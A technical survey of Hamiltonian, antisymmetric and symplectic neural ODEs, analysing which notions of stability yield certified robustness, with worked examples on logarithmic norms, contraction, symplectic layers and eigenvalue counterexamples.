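# Hamiltonian, antisymmetric and symplectic neural ODEs: stability without contraction

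## Neural networks as flows, and what a robustness certificate needs

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network whose internal state changes continuously according to a differential equation shaped by training. In Hamiltonian, antisymmetric and symplectic neural ODEs, the equation is chosen so that it conserves an energy-like quantity, or so that the eigenvalues of its Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives) are imaginary. The original aim was to train very deep networks without the training signal vanishing or exploding as it passes through the layers. Researchers describe such networks as stable. A network is robust if a slight change to its input, such as faint noise on a photograph, does not change its answer. Whether stability implies robustness depends on which of several properties "stable" refers to.

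### From residual layers to a differential equation

A plain feed-forward network replaces its state at every layer. A residual network adds a correction to it instead:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h f(xₖ, θₖ)

Here xₖ is the list of numbers that makes up the state at layer k, θₖ holds the trainable weights of that layer, and h is a positive number. The function f is usually a matrix multiplication followed by an activation function such as tanh. The same formula is one step of the forward Euler method, the simplest numerical recipe for a differential equation: evaluate the velocity f at the present point, then move along it for a time h. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, put the factor h into the residual layer to allow this reading, and they analysed the network through the equation that it approximates:

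x′(t) = f(x(t), θ(t)), for t from 0 to T

Each layer is a time step of length h, so fifty layers with h = 0.1 correspond to T = 5. The map from each starting point x(0) to its end point x(T) is the flow of the equation.

A classifier built on a flow also needs an encoder before the flow and a read-out after it. *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) uses this standard arrangement. The encoder turns the input u, such as the pixels of an image, into x(0), the flow carries x(0) to x(T), and the read-out turns x(T) into one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. With a linear read-out, the scores are F(u) = W x(T) + c, where W is a trained matrix and c a trained vector. In the paper's digit-recognition experiments, the encoder is a single convolutional layer.

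### One matrix for gradients and for perturbations

Take a solution x(t) and a second one, x(t) + δ(t), that starts very close to it. Subtracting one equation from the other gives δ′ = f(x + δ) − f(x), which for small δ is approximately J(t) δ, where J(t) is the Jacobian of f at the point x(t). The approximation becomes exact in the limit of vanishing δ. Since the limiting equation is linear, a single matrix Φ(t, s) carries every small perturbation from time s to time t. This is the sensitivity matrix, the derivative of x(t) with respect to x(s), and it obeys

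Φ′ = J(t) Φ, with Φ(s, s) = I

where the prime means the derivative in t and I is the identity matrix. Even with constant weights, J(t) generally varies, because the state moves through regions where the activation function has different slopes. In the layered network, Φ is simply a product of factors I + hJₖ, one for each layer.

Training uses this matrix to carry gradients backward. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to x(s) equals the transpose of Φ(T, s) times the gradient with respect to x(T). Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, therefore speak of the backward sensitivity matrix. Training depends on its norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector (lengths are Euclidean throughout). If the norm is tiny, the early layers receive almost no gradient and learning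 stalls far from any optimum, and if it is huge, the updates become erratic or overflow. These two problems, known as vanishing and exploding gradients, are common in deep networks.

When s = 0, the matrix read forwards measures how far a disturbance of the encoded input displaces the final state. Haber and Ruthotto already noted that an exploding gradient means the output is unstable with respect to the input, a weakness that adversarial attacks exploit by searching for the most damaging small perturbation. Zakwan and colleagues use this connection formally, applying a bound on the gradients over the whole interval from 0 to T to obtain a bound on input-output sensitivity.

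Training becomes harder when Φ is too small or too large, but only a Φ that is too large weakens a bound on the effect of perturbations. Training also depends on Φ only along the trajectories of the training data, while a guarantee for every input within some distance of u has to cover every trajectory that starts from those inputs. If the norm of Φ(T, 0) stays below L for all starting points, integrating along the straight line between two of them shows that the flow never stretches the distance between them by more than a factor of L.

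### The certified radius

A map's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. When maps are applied one after another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of their constants, so a neural ODE classifier's constant is at most the encoder's constant times the flow's constant times the norm of W. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) gives a bound of this kind, which multiplies the norms of the two outer matrices by an exponential that bounds the flow's constant.

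*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes robustness from certifiability. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance from an input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. The paper defines a certificate as a radius that can be computed from the model and within which the predicted class provably does not change, though that class may be wrong. Exact verification of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-complete and can become infeasible as networks grow, but if a Lipschitz constant is known, a single forward pass is enough to compute a certificate.

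The derivation is short. Suppose class y has the top score at input u, and let the margin M be that score minus the best score among the other classes. A perturbation of length r moves the vector of scores by at most L r. The gap between class y and a rival j is the scalar product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in place y, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the gap changes by at most √2 L r, and class y keeps its lead as long as this is less than M:

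certified radius = M / (√2 L)

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, credit the result to Tsuzuku and colleagues, who published it in 2018.

For a three-class example, let the scores be 5, 3 and 1, and let the encoder, the flow and the read-out have Lipschitz constants 2, 1 and 2. Then the margin M is 2, L is at most 4, and the certified radius is 2 / (1.414 × 4), or about 0.354. A perturbation of this length can move the score vector by at most 1.414. The worst such move lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, which gives 4, 4 and 1, a tie. The third class cannot tie with the first unless the perturbation is at least twice as long. If the flow's constant were 10 instead of 1, the certified radius for the same scores would be only 0.035.

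A large margin alone therefore does not show that a network is robust. Multiplying the read-out by ten turns the scores into 50, 30 and 10, but it also multiplies L by ten, so the radius does not change. Brau and colleagues note that a standard network may have a far larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one, yet a far smaller change to the input may reduce that margin to zero. They also warn against estimating L by simply multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers, because the product is usually much too large and the resulting radius correspondingly small.

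The usual Lipschitz bound for a residual layer x + h f(x), which is 1 plus h times the Lipschitz constant of f, can be very loose. Take the rotation of the plane, x₁′ = −x₂ and x₂′ = x₁, whose velocity field has Lipschitz constant 1. For fifty layers with h = 0.1, the bound is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, but the layers stretch distances by a factor of only 1.28, and the continuous rotation does not stretch them at all. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the correction h f(x) points in the same direction as the state, while in a rotation the correction is at right angles to the state.

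### The logarithmic norm

What is missing is a measure of growth that takes direction into account. For a small perturbation δ,

d/dt ‖δ‖² = 2 δᵀJδ = 2 δᵀSδ, where S = (J + Jᵀ)/2

The antisymmetric part of J has dropped out, because δᵀAδ = 0 for every antisymmetric A (every matrix equal to minus its transpose). Only the symmetric part S can change the length of δ, and the fastest rate at which it can do so is its largest eigenvalue. This number is the Euclidean logarithmic norm of J, written μ(J). It follows that

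‖Φ(t, s)‖ ≤ exp( ∫ μ(J(τ)) dτ ), integrating from s to t

If μ(J) never exceeds a constant μ at any state or time, the flow has a Lipschitz constant of at most exp(μT).

The logarithmic norm is useful because it can be negative, which also means that it is not a true norm. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced it independently in 1958 to bound the errors of numerical solvers. Söderlind (2006), in *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory*, stresses that Dahlquist's inequalities distinguish forward from reverse time, which an ordinary norm cannot do because J and −J have the same norm. For the rotation, μ = 0 and the bound is exactly 1 at every depth, while the cruder estimate exp(‖J‖T) gives 148 at T = 5. The proof in *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) also shows that, for a constant matrix, no smaller exponential rate gives a valid bound at all times.

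Certifying a trained network requires a bound on the logarithmic norm μ of its Jacobian. For the common form f(x) = σ(Ax + b), with activation function σ, the Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes that depends on the state. Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, therefore maximise μ(DA) over every D that the activation function allows, which is itself a nontrivial optimisation problem. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) reports that ordinary training tends not to make this maximum small enough, and replaces A with the nearest matrix that meets a chosen target.

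### Contraction

A negative logarithmic norm leads to the strongest property considered here. A neural ODE is contracting if there are constants C and ρ > 0 such that any two of its solutions satisfy

‖x̃(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ C exp(−ρt) ‖x̃(0) − x(0)‖

In their 2022 paper Zakwan and colleagues allow any positive C. Three years later Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, fix C = 1. In the Euclidean norm the stricter version holds exactly when μ(J) ≤ −ρ at every state and time. (The 2025 paper writes the condition as J + Jᵀ being less than −ρI. Because that sum is twice the symmetric part, the rate it secures is ρ/2, not the stated ρ.)

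The constant C enters the certificate directly because a classifier stops at a finite time T. In the system x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂, both eigenvalues are −1 and every trajectory converges to the origin. Yet by t = 1 the flow has stretched some perturbations by a factor of 3.7, and the certificate for a network that reads out its answer at that time must include this factor. The system satisfies the looser definition, for instance with ρ = 0.5 and C of about 7.4, but not the stricter one, since its logarithmic norm is +4. The 2025 paper objects to designs that rely on eventual convergence alone because the distance between trajectories can first become arbitrarily large in finite time.

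### Four properties under one name

At least four different things go by the name of stability in this literature.

1. **Bounded states.** Each trajectory stays within a bounded region however large T is. This concerns one trajectory at a time and does not compare neighbours.
2. **No Jacobian eigenvalue with a positive real part.** Haber and Ruthotto ask for this together with slowly changing weights. They then narrow it to real parts close to zero, the eigenvalue criterion, because strongly negative ones erase the differences between inputs that the network is supposed to tell apart.
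3. **Perturbations never grow.** This holds when μ(J) ≤ 0 everywhere, and the flow then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Guglielmi and colleagues already call this case contractive and reserve "strictly contractive" for μ < 0.
4. **Perturbations shrink.** This is contraction with C = 1.

The fourth property implies the third, and the third implies the second, since no eigenvalue has a real part above μ(J). None of these implications runs backwards. Three linear systems in the plane are enough to show it:

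| | Rotation | Shear | Decaying spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | x₁′ = −x₂, x₂′ = x₁ | x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = 0 | x₁′ = −0.5x₁ − x₂, x₂′ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ |
| Eigenvalues | ±i | 0, 0 | −0.5 ± i |
| Logarithmic norm | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Largest stretch at t = 5 | 1 | 5.19 | 0.08 |
| Bounded states | yes | no | yes |
| No eigenvalue with positive real part | yes | yes | yes |
| Perturbations never grow | yes | no | yes |
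| Perturbations shrink | no | no | yes |

All three flows have a "yes" in the eigenvalue row, although each treats a perturbation differently. Guglielmi and colleagues and Galimberti and colleagues both point out that when the Jacobian changes along the trajectory, as it does in nearly every trained network, its eigenvalues at each instant do not determine even long-run stability.

Bounded states don't guarantee that neighbouring states stay close either, though linear examples don't show this. Galimberti and colleagues describe a two-dimensional network with tanh activation in which every state follows a closed orbit. The time to complete an orbit depends on its energy, so two neighbouring states with different energies gradually separate until they are on opposite sides of their orbits.

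A certificate needs a known, small bound on Φ that holds for all the trajectories in question. The first two properties give no bound, the third gives one that does not worsen with depth, and the fourth gives one that improves with depth. The rotation conserves x₁² + x₂². The shear describes a free particle with position x₁ and velocity x₂, so it conserves kinetic energy, yet two such particles with slightly different speeds drift apart without limit. The remaining question is which of the four properties energy conservation guarantees once the equation is nonlinear and training has chosen the weights.

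## How conserving networks are built

Researchers arrived at conserving networks by asking which weight matrices let a signal pass through many layers without growing or fading. Haber and Ruthotto illustrated the question with three tiny residual networks. Each has two state variables, ten identical layers, tanh activation, a step of h = 0.1 and no bias. They differ only in the weight matrix (a semicolon separates the rows):

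K₊ = (2, −2; 0, 2)

K₋ = (−2, 0; 2, −2)

K₀ = (0, −1; 1, 0)

With K₊, whose eigenvalues are both 2, the states move apart. For example, the points (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) start close together and move in opposite directions. With K₋, whose eigenvalues are both −2, every state moves toward the origin. With K₀, whose eigenvalues are ±i, the states rotate around the origin. Close to the origin, where tanh is nearly the identity, ten layers multiply the size of a perturbation by up to 13.2 with K₊, at most 0.31 with K₋, and 1.05 with K₀.

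Recovering the differences between inputs from the collapsed output under K₋ is like running the heat equation backwards. This problem led Haber and Ruthotto to the eigenvalue criterion, though they acknowledged that a moderately lossy network may help when the input is noisy.

Haber and Ruthotto had also linked unstable propagation to adversarial attacks, so the criterion seemed to offer a way to make networks robust as well. Galimberti, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2021) went further in *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks*, citing Haber and Ruthotto for the claim that such dynamics guarantee reduced sensitivity to attacks. The evidence for that claim was an eigenvalue argument and a few plotted trajectories, but the shear discussed earlier shows that eigenvalues alone don't guarantee this.

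### The antisymmetric network

The simplest way to meet the criterion is to make the weight matrix antisymmetric:

x′ = σ(Ax + b), with A = K − Kᵀ

Training can adjust K freely because the subtraction makes A antisymmetric for any K. For n state variables, A has n(n−1)/2 independent entries, about half as many as an unrestricted matrix.

The weight matrix A of this network is antisymmetric, but its Jacobian DA generally isn't, because multiplying by the diagonal slope matrix D destroys the antisymmetry. Haber and Ruthotto introduced the network as one with an antisymmetric Jacobian. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are still imaginary, which follows from the fact that XY and YX have the same eigenvalues for any square matrices X and Y. Activation slopes are never negative, so D has a real square root, and DA is the product of D^½ and D^½A. Swapping these factors gives D^½AD^½, which is antisymmetric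 and so has only imaginary eigenvalues (zero included). The argument also covers ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs.

If the weights do not change with time, the network also conserves an energy. Let G be the integral of the activation function, so that G′ = σ. For tanh, G(z) = log cosh z. Apply G to every component of Ax + b and add up the results:

E(x) = Σᵢ G((Ax + b)ᵢ)

Along a trajectory, the chain rule gives E′ = σᵀAx′, where σ stands for the vector σ(Ax + b). Since x′ = σ(Ax + b), this becomes E′ = σᵀAσ, which is zero for every antisymmetric A.

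For tanh and an invertible A, conserving the energy E keeps the states bounded. Since log cosh z is at least |z| − log 2, the absolute values of the components of Ax + b sum to at most E + n log 2. If A is not invertible, the states can be unbounded. For example, if A = 0 and b is nonzero, the state drifts at constant speed forever, even though its energy is constant and all the eigenvalues are zero.

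In a trained network the weights normally differ from layer to layer. The energy then changes at the rate σᵀ(A′x + b′), which can be positive or negative. To keep this change small, Haber and Ruthotto added a penalty on the squared difference between the weights of neighbouring layers. Ordinary weight decay does not do this, because it limits only the size of the weights. Even without the penalty, the eigenvalues are imaginary at every instant and the flow preserves volume. The diagonal of A is zero, so the trace of DA, which is the rate of volume change, is also zero.

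### Pairs of variables

An antisymmetric matrix has to be square. Haber and Ruthotto removed this restriction by splitting the state into two parts, y and z, each of which drives the other:

y′ = σ(Kz + b₁)

z′ = −σ(Kᵀy + b₂)

K may now have any shape. y starts as the encoded input and z starts at zero. The Jacobian is again a diagonal matrix of slopes times an antisymmetric matrix, which now has zero blocks on the diagonal, K in the upper right and −Kᵀ in the lower left. The same proof about eigenvalues applies. For constant weights, the sum of G over all components of Kz + b₁ and Kᵀy + b₂ stays constant, because the contributions of y′ and z′ to its rate of change cancel.

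Classical mechanics was the model for this construction. In mechanics, a Hamiltonian H(y, z) gives the energy as a function of positions y and momenta z, and the equations of motion are y′ = ∂H/∂z and z′ = −∂H/∂y, up to a choice of sign. Haber and Ruthotto did not name a Hamiltonian for their paired network, and its equations do not quite have this form. Differentiating the energy above with respect to z gives Kᵀσ(Kz + b₁), where the leading Kᵀ is a factor that the network's equation lacks.

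Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks*, put that factor in, because the original version had proved too limited in their experiments:

y′ = K₁ᵀσ(K₁z + b₁)

z′ = −K₂ᵀσ(K₂y + b₂)

These equations are Hamilton's equations for H = Σ G(K₁z + b₁) + Σ G(K₂y + b₂), where the sums run over components. Constraining the network in this way lowered accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A version with 1.68 million parameters classified 94.02% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.26% for an ordinary residual network of similar size.

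In a second-order variant, the network determines the acceleration of the state, y″ = −Kᵀσ(Ky + b). Like a mass moving in a potential, the state conserves the sum of its kinetic energy ½‖y′‖² and its potential energy Σ G(Ky + b), where G′ = σ.

### The general form

Galimberti and colleagues brought these networks together in a single equation. Take the energy H(x) = Σᵢ G((Kx + b)ᵢ) with an arbitrary matrix K, and multiply its gradient by an antisymmetric matrix Ω (J in their notation):

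x′ = Ω∇H(x) = ΩKᵀσ(Kx + b)

When the weights are constant, H is conserved, since H′ = ∇HᵀΩ∇H = 0 for antisymmetric Ω. The Jacobian is ΩKᵀDK. Because KᵀDK is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, it has a real square root, and the argument used for DA shows that the Jacobian's eigenvalues are imaginary. The Jacobian's trace is also zero, so the flow preserves volume.

The earlier networks correspond to particular choices of K and Ω. The table also gives the number of parameters per layer for a four-dimensional state and the test accuracy that Galimberti and colleagues obtained with four layers on the "Swiss roll", a set of points on two intertwined spirals.

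| Network | K | Ω | Parameters per layer | Accuracy, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | stacked antisymmetric matrix A | −A⁻¹ | 8 | 77.1% |
| Antisymmetric | A | −A⁻¹ | 10 | 79.7% |
| Two-matrix Hamiltonian | blocks (0, K₁; K₂, 0) | blocks (0, I; −I, 0) | 12 | 90.1% |
| General | unrestricted | blocks (0, I; −I, 0) | 20 | 93.6% |

The general form is the most accurate but has the most parameters. Galimberti and colleagues report that networks with equal numbers of parameters perform similarly. At 64 layers, all four forms reach at least 99.8% accuracy. The choice of Ω matters in shallow networks. In the conference version of their work, a four-layer network whose Ω had ones above the diagonal and minus ones below it reached 98.9% without any additional parameters.

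The networks in the first two rows fit the general form only if A is invertible, which is impossible when the total number of state variables is odd. Haber and Ruthotto's demonstration of the paired network uses a 3 × 2 matrix and therefore has five state variables, so it falls outside the general form, although it conserves its energy. Even when A is invertible, Ω is the negative inverse of the weights and changes whenever they do. Galimberti and colleagues prove that gradients cannot vanish if Ω is the same in all layers, so their theorem does not apply to a trained antisymmetric network whose weights vary with depth.

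### Networks that learn a physical energy

The name "Hamiltonian neural network" also refers to a different family of models, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019 to predict physical systems such as a pendulum. These networks learn the function H itself from measured trajectories, so that its gradient reproduces the observed motion. In a conserving classifier, by contrast, the state is a list of features, the energy has no physical meaning, and the designer fixes its form in advance. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), however, use the name for the classifier type in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*.

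A real system's energy need not split into one part that depends on positions and another that depends on momenta, whereas someone designing a classifier can choose an energy that does. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) deals with energies that don't split. Suitable solvers for these have to solve an equation at every step, and backpropagation through them is harder. *Learning Hamiltonian Systems with Pseudo-symplectic Neural Network* (2025) describes SympNet, which stacks simple symplectic modules instead of using a numerical solver. SympNet can approximate any symplectic map, but it typically needs many modules to do so.

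Some recent work, such as *LeHami* (2026), lies between the two families. *LeHami* deals with world models, which are networks that predict how observations change in response to actions. An encoder turns each observation into a hidden state, and a Hamiltonian flow with a learned energy advances that state in place of the usual predictor. The training trajectories are not labeled with the underlying physical state.

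### From the equation to layers

All the conservation results so far concern the differential equation. A computer runs layers, and the most obvious way to construct them, forward Euler, spoils conservation. Consider a rotation at frequency ω, with x₁′ = −ωx₂ and x₂′ = ωx₁. A forward Euler step moves the state along the tangent of its circle, at right angles to the radius, so by Pythagoras every layer multiplies the length by

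√(1 + h²ω²)

With h = 0.1 and ω = 1, this factor is only 1.005 per layer, but after a thousand layers the length has grown by a factor of 145. Ehrhardt and colleagues set the corresponding calculation for the energy as an exercise. Over a fixed time T, the length grows by a factor of roughly exp(hω²T/2), so smaller steps reduce the growth but require proportionally more layers.

The same factor appears for any Jacobian with an eigenvalue iω, because the step matrix I + hJ then has the eigenvalue 1 + ihω. Forward Euler therefore violates the stability condition |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every nonzero imaginary eigenvalue. Galimberti and colleagues warn that features may grow exponentially with depth as a result. In tanh networks with bounded weights, such growth can occur only over a limited range near the origin, because tanh never exceeds 1 in magnitude. In the antisymmetric network, no layer can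 move the state by more than h√n, so the state grows at most linearly with depth.

Semi-implicit Euler avoids the outward drift by updating half of the state first and using the new values to update the other half. For a state x = (p, q), one layer of the general Hamiltonian network is

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ − h K_qᵀ σ(K_q qⱼ + b_q)

qⱼ₊₁ = qⱼ + h K_pᵀ σ(K_p pⱼ₊₁ + b_p)

The only difference from forward Euler is that the second line uses pⱼ₊₁ instead of pⱼ. Both lines are explicit formulas because the energy splits into a function of p and a function of q. Otherwise pⱼ₊₁ would appear on both sides of the first line, and computing each layer would require solving an equation. The Verlet layers of Haber and Ruthotto and of Chang, Meng and colleagues have the same alternating structure, and Galimberti and colleagues note that the two methods coincide here.

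For the rotation, with c = hω, the alternating layer conserves p² + q² − cpq exactly, as can be checked by substitution. This quantity differs slightly from the original energy, but for c < 2 its level curves are ellipses, and a state that starts on one stays on it. The state's length therefore never changes by more than a factor of √((2 + c)/(2 − c)), which is 1.051 for h = 0.1 and ω = 1, for any number of layers. If c exceeds 2, the level curves are no longer closed and the states grow without bound, so the fastest rotation in the network still limits the step size.

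Haber and Ruthotto tested their layers by sending two points through 500 and then 5,000 identical ones, using Verlet for the paired network and the related leapfrog method for a second-order one. The features neither exploded nor vanished. These runs demonstrate bounded states, the weakest of the four properties.

### Why the alternating layers are symplectic

A map is symplectic if its derivative M satisfies MᵀQM = Q for a fixed antisymmetric matrix Q. In the plane, this means the map preserves areas and orientation. In higher dimensions, it requires more than preserving volume.

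The first line of the layer changes p by an amount that depends only on q. Its derivative M has the blocks (I, −hB; 0, I), where B = K_qᵀDK_q. If Q has the blocks (0, I; −I, 0), then MᵀQM equals Q plus one extra block, h(B − Bᵀ), which vanishes because B is symmetric. M therefore satisfies the symplectic condition MᵀQM = Q, and so does the derivative of the second line. The product of two matrices that satisfy this condition also satisfies it, so a network of such layers is symplectic at any depth and for any weights, even if they change abruptly from layer to layer. Galimberti and colleagues use this property to derive a lower bound of 1 on the norm of the sensitivity matrix.

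The symmetry of B comes from the transposed matrix in front of σ. Haber and Ruthotto's paired layer has no such matrix, so its half-steps have derivatives such as −hDKᵀ, which need not be symmetric or even square. They call the layer symplectic. For constant weights this is correct in an unusual sense, because the relation holds with Q equal to the stacked weight matrix. When the weights change between layers, Q changes too, so the relation no longer carries over to the product of the layers' derivatives.

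An integrator can also remain symplectic when outside signals act on the system. The leapfrog steps in *LeHami* are exactly symplectic for any sequence of actions, as long as each action is constant within a step.

### Diffusion as a numerical repair

The antisymmetric network has no natural division into p and q. One remedy is the midpoint rule, which Chang, Meng and colleagues used:

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ₋₁ + 2hσ(Axⱼ + b)

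For a rotation with hω < 1, its growth factor is exactly 1. Haber and Ruthotto instead kept forward Euler and subtracted a small multiple of the identity from the weight matrix:

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ + hσ(½(K − Kᵀ − γI)xⱼ + b)

They called this term diffusion and said they added it to stabilise forward Euler. They wrote that γ could be zero with a better integration method. They mentioned only in passing that a small γ might also improve robustness to noise, and warned that a large one would make learning ill-posed. Only later work treated such a term as a source of contraction.

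Chang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AntisymmetricRNN*, carried the idea over to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and use the same weights at each step. If uₜ is the item read at step t, the update is

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + h tanh((W − Wᵀ − γI)xₜ₋₁ + Vuₜ + b)

The demonstration uses two state variables, no input and no bias. With h = 0.1 and eigenvalues ±2i, the states spiral outwards. Setting γ = 0.15 moves the eigenvalues to −0.15 ± 2i, and in the published plot the trajectory then stays at a constant distance from the origin.

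At the origin itself, however, this γ is too small. The growth factor per step is

|1 + 0.1(−0.15 ± 2i)| = √(0.985² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.0051

Without diffusion it is 1.0198, so the repair removes about three quarters of the excess growth but not all of it. For a factor of at most 1, γ has to satisfy (1 − hγ)² + h²ω² ≤ 1. The smallest value that does so is

γ = (1 − √(1 − h²ω²)) / h

which for h = 0.1 and ω = 2 is about 0.202.

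Tanh flattens farther from the origin, which keeps the plotted trajectories from spiralling away. A lower effective slope reduces the Euler error more than the leak, because the error depends on the square of the rotation speed, while the leak is proportional to the slope. If both components have the same effective slope, the factor drops below 1 once that slope is less than about 0.75. The states can therefore settle at a distance from the origin where the numerical growth and the leak balance. The origin remains unstable, and two states that start very close to it still move apart at first.

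If hω is greater than 1, the square root in the formula is not real, and no amount of diffusion stabilises the step. For small hω, the required γ is about hω²/2, so the fastest rotation determines it, but the diffusion also damps slow components. In the example, γ = 0.202 reduces a component that does not rotate at all to 36% of its initial size in fifty steps.

In one experiment, Chang, Chen and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs fed in row by row over 32 steps, followed by 968 steps of random noise. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, scored 11.6%, barely better than guessing. The antisymmetric network scored 48.3%. Adding a gate, which scales each component of the update by a learned number between 0 and 1, raised this to 54.7%. But a gated network with an unrestricted weight matrix scored 46.2%, so most of the advantage over the LSTM did not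 depend on antisymmetry.

The gate can also make the network violate the eigenvalue criterion that motivated its design. DA can have real eigenvalues when the diagonal entries of D have different signs, although the paper states that its eigenvalues are imaginary for every invertible diagonal matrix D. For example, if D has diagonal entries 1 and −1 and A = K₀, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Without a gate, the entries of D are all positive because they are slopes of tanh, but the gate adds a term to each entry, the slope of the gate multiplied by a tanh value, which may be negative.

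### Running the layers backwards

An alternating layer is easy to invert. Given pⱼ₊₁ and qⱼ₊₁, the second line of the layer yields qⱼ, and then the first yields pⱼ. Backpropagation can recompute the intermediate states this way instead of storing them. Chang, Meng and colleagues used this to train a 1,202-layer network on a single machine with 10 GB of GPU memory. The network reached 93.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.07% for a conventional residual network with as many layers and twice as many parameters. They point out that an algebraic inverse is of little use if errors grow exponentially in either direction, so reversible layers also need to be stable.

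Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) applied the same scheme to language models in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*. In their Hamiltonian variant, attention (the component that moves information between words) updates one half of the state, and an ordinary feed-forward network updates the other. The memory for stored activations no longer grows with depth, but training typically takes 30 to 50% more computation. They also describe the variant as conserving a discrete form of energy, but a network can be reversible without doing so. Any two functions can serve as the half-steps of an invertible, volume-preserving layer. For the layer to be symplectic in the standard sense, the derivatives of both functions must be symmetric, and those of ordinary attention and feed-forward blocks generally are not.

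## Imaginary eigenvalues do not bound the growth of a perturbation

In the conserving networks described so far, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are imaginary at every instant. This does not guarantee that a perturbation keeps roughly its original size as it passes through the layers, although the networks' designers concluded that it does. Networks with two or four variables are enough to show why the conclusion does not follow.

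### The argument from eigenvalues

Chang, Chen and colleagues gave the reasoning in most detail. They claim in Proposition 1 that a solution of a differential equation is stable if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian ever has a positive real part. They define a solution as stable if, for any chosen distance, every other solution that starts close enough stays within that distance of it forever. The shear described earlier is a counterexample to the proposition.

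They then apply the idea to the sensitivity matrix, which obeys Φ′ = JΦ. If J is constant and has a full set of eigenvectors, the solution is

Φ(t, 0) = P exp(Λt) P⁻¹

where the columns of P are the eigenvectors and Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. When these are imaginary, the diagonal entries of exp(Λt) all have absolute value 1. From this, Chang, Chen and colleagues infer that the magnitude of Φ is approximately constant, so that gradients neither explode nor vanish.

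This works only if the Jacobian is constant or nearly constant and has a full set of eigenvectors, and if P is well conditioned. In general, the norm of P exp(Λt) P⁻¹ is bounded only by the condition number of P, which is the norm of P times the norm of P⁻¹ and can be arbitrarily large. Chang, Chen and colleagues assume a nearly constant Jacobian in the main text and a full set of eigenvectors in an appendix, but they do not discuss conditioning.

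They argue that the Jacobian is nearly constant because the activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, from which they infer that J changes smoothly. They also call the effect of inputs and biases on stability insignificant, because both act on J only through these slopes. But a slope can jump from 0 to 1 without leaving that range, so the bound does not imply that J changes smoothly.

Haber and Ruthotto were more careful on this point and required the weights to change sufficiently slowly. But they took a different shortcut, using the eigenvalues of the weight matrix in place of those of the Jacobian because activation slopes are never negative. *Stable Tensor Neural Networks for Rapid Deep Learning* (2018) uses the same criterion and shortcut for networks whose weights are multidimensional arrays. The replacement is safe for an antisymmetric matrix, as the proof about DA showed, but not in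 general. For example, the matrix (1, −2; 2, −2) has eigenvalues −0.5 ± 1.32i, but if the two slopes are 1 and 0.1, the Jacobian is (1, −2; 0.2, −0.2), with eigenvalues 0.4 ± 0.2i.

Chang, Meng and colleagues linked the criterion to robustness, as Haber and Ruthotto did, and offered it as a way to build networks "guaranteed to be stable".

### Growth with a constant Jacobian

Consider the antisymmetric network x′ = tanh(Ax + b) with two variables, where A is the rotation matrix (0, −1; 1, 0). Suppose the inputs to the two tanh functions are 0 and 1.818, which makes the slopes 1 and 0.1. A small perturbation then obeys

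δ₁′ = −δ₂

δ₂′ = 0.1 δ₁

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are ±0.316i, so the perturbation rotates, but it follows an ellipse because it conserves 0.1δ₁² + δ₂². The ellipse is √10, or about 3.16, times as long as it is wide. A perturbation that starts at (0, 1) reaches (−3.16, 0) a quarter turn later, after 4.97 time units. This growth appears in the logarithmic norm but not in the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. The symmetric part of the Jacobian has eigenvalues ±0.45, so at any moment perturbations in some directions grow at a rate of 0.45.

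For any antisymmetric A and constant positive slopes, a perturbation can grow by at most the square root of the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. This follows from writing DA as D^½(D^½AD^½)D^(−½), where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes and the matrix in brackets is antisymmetric, so it generates a rotation. In a tanh network whose activation inputs have absolute values of at most z, this limit is at most cosh z, which is 3.16 for z = 1.818 and 74 for z = 5. A growth factor of 74 may be harmless for training, but it would make a certified radius 74 times smaller.

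If the second neuron saturates completely, its slope is 0, so δ₂ stops changing and δ₁ grows at the constant rate −δ₂. The network has then become a shear, and its Jacobian no longer has a full set of eigenvectors. Galimberti and colleagues proved in the conference version of their work that the Jacobian of a Hamiltonian network always has a full set, but the proof requires KᵀDK to be positive definite, which rules out zero slopes such as ReLU's.

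The slope of tanh never reaches zero, but this makes little practical difference. At an input of 5, the slope is 0.00018 and a quarter turn takes 117 time units. In the first ten time units, the perturbation (0, 1) grows tenfold, as it would under the exact shear.

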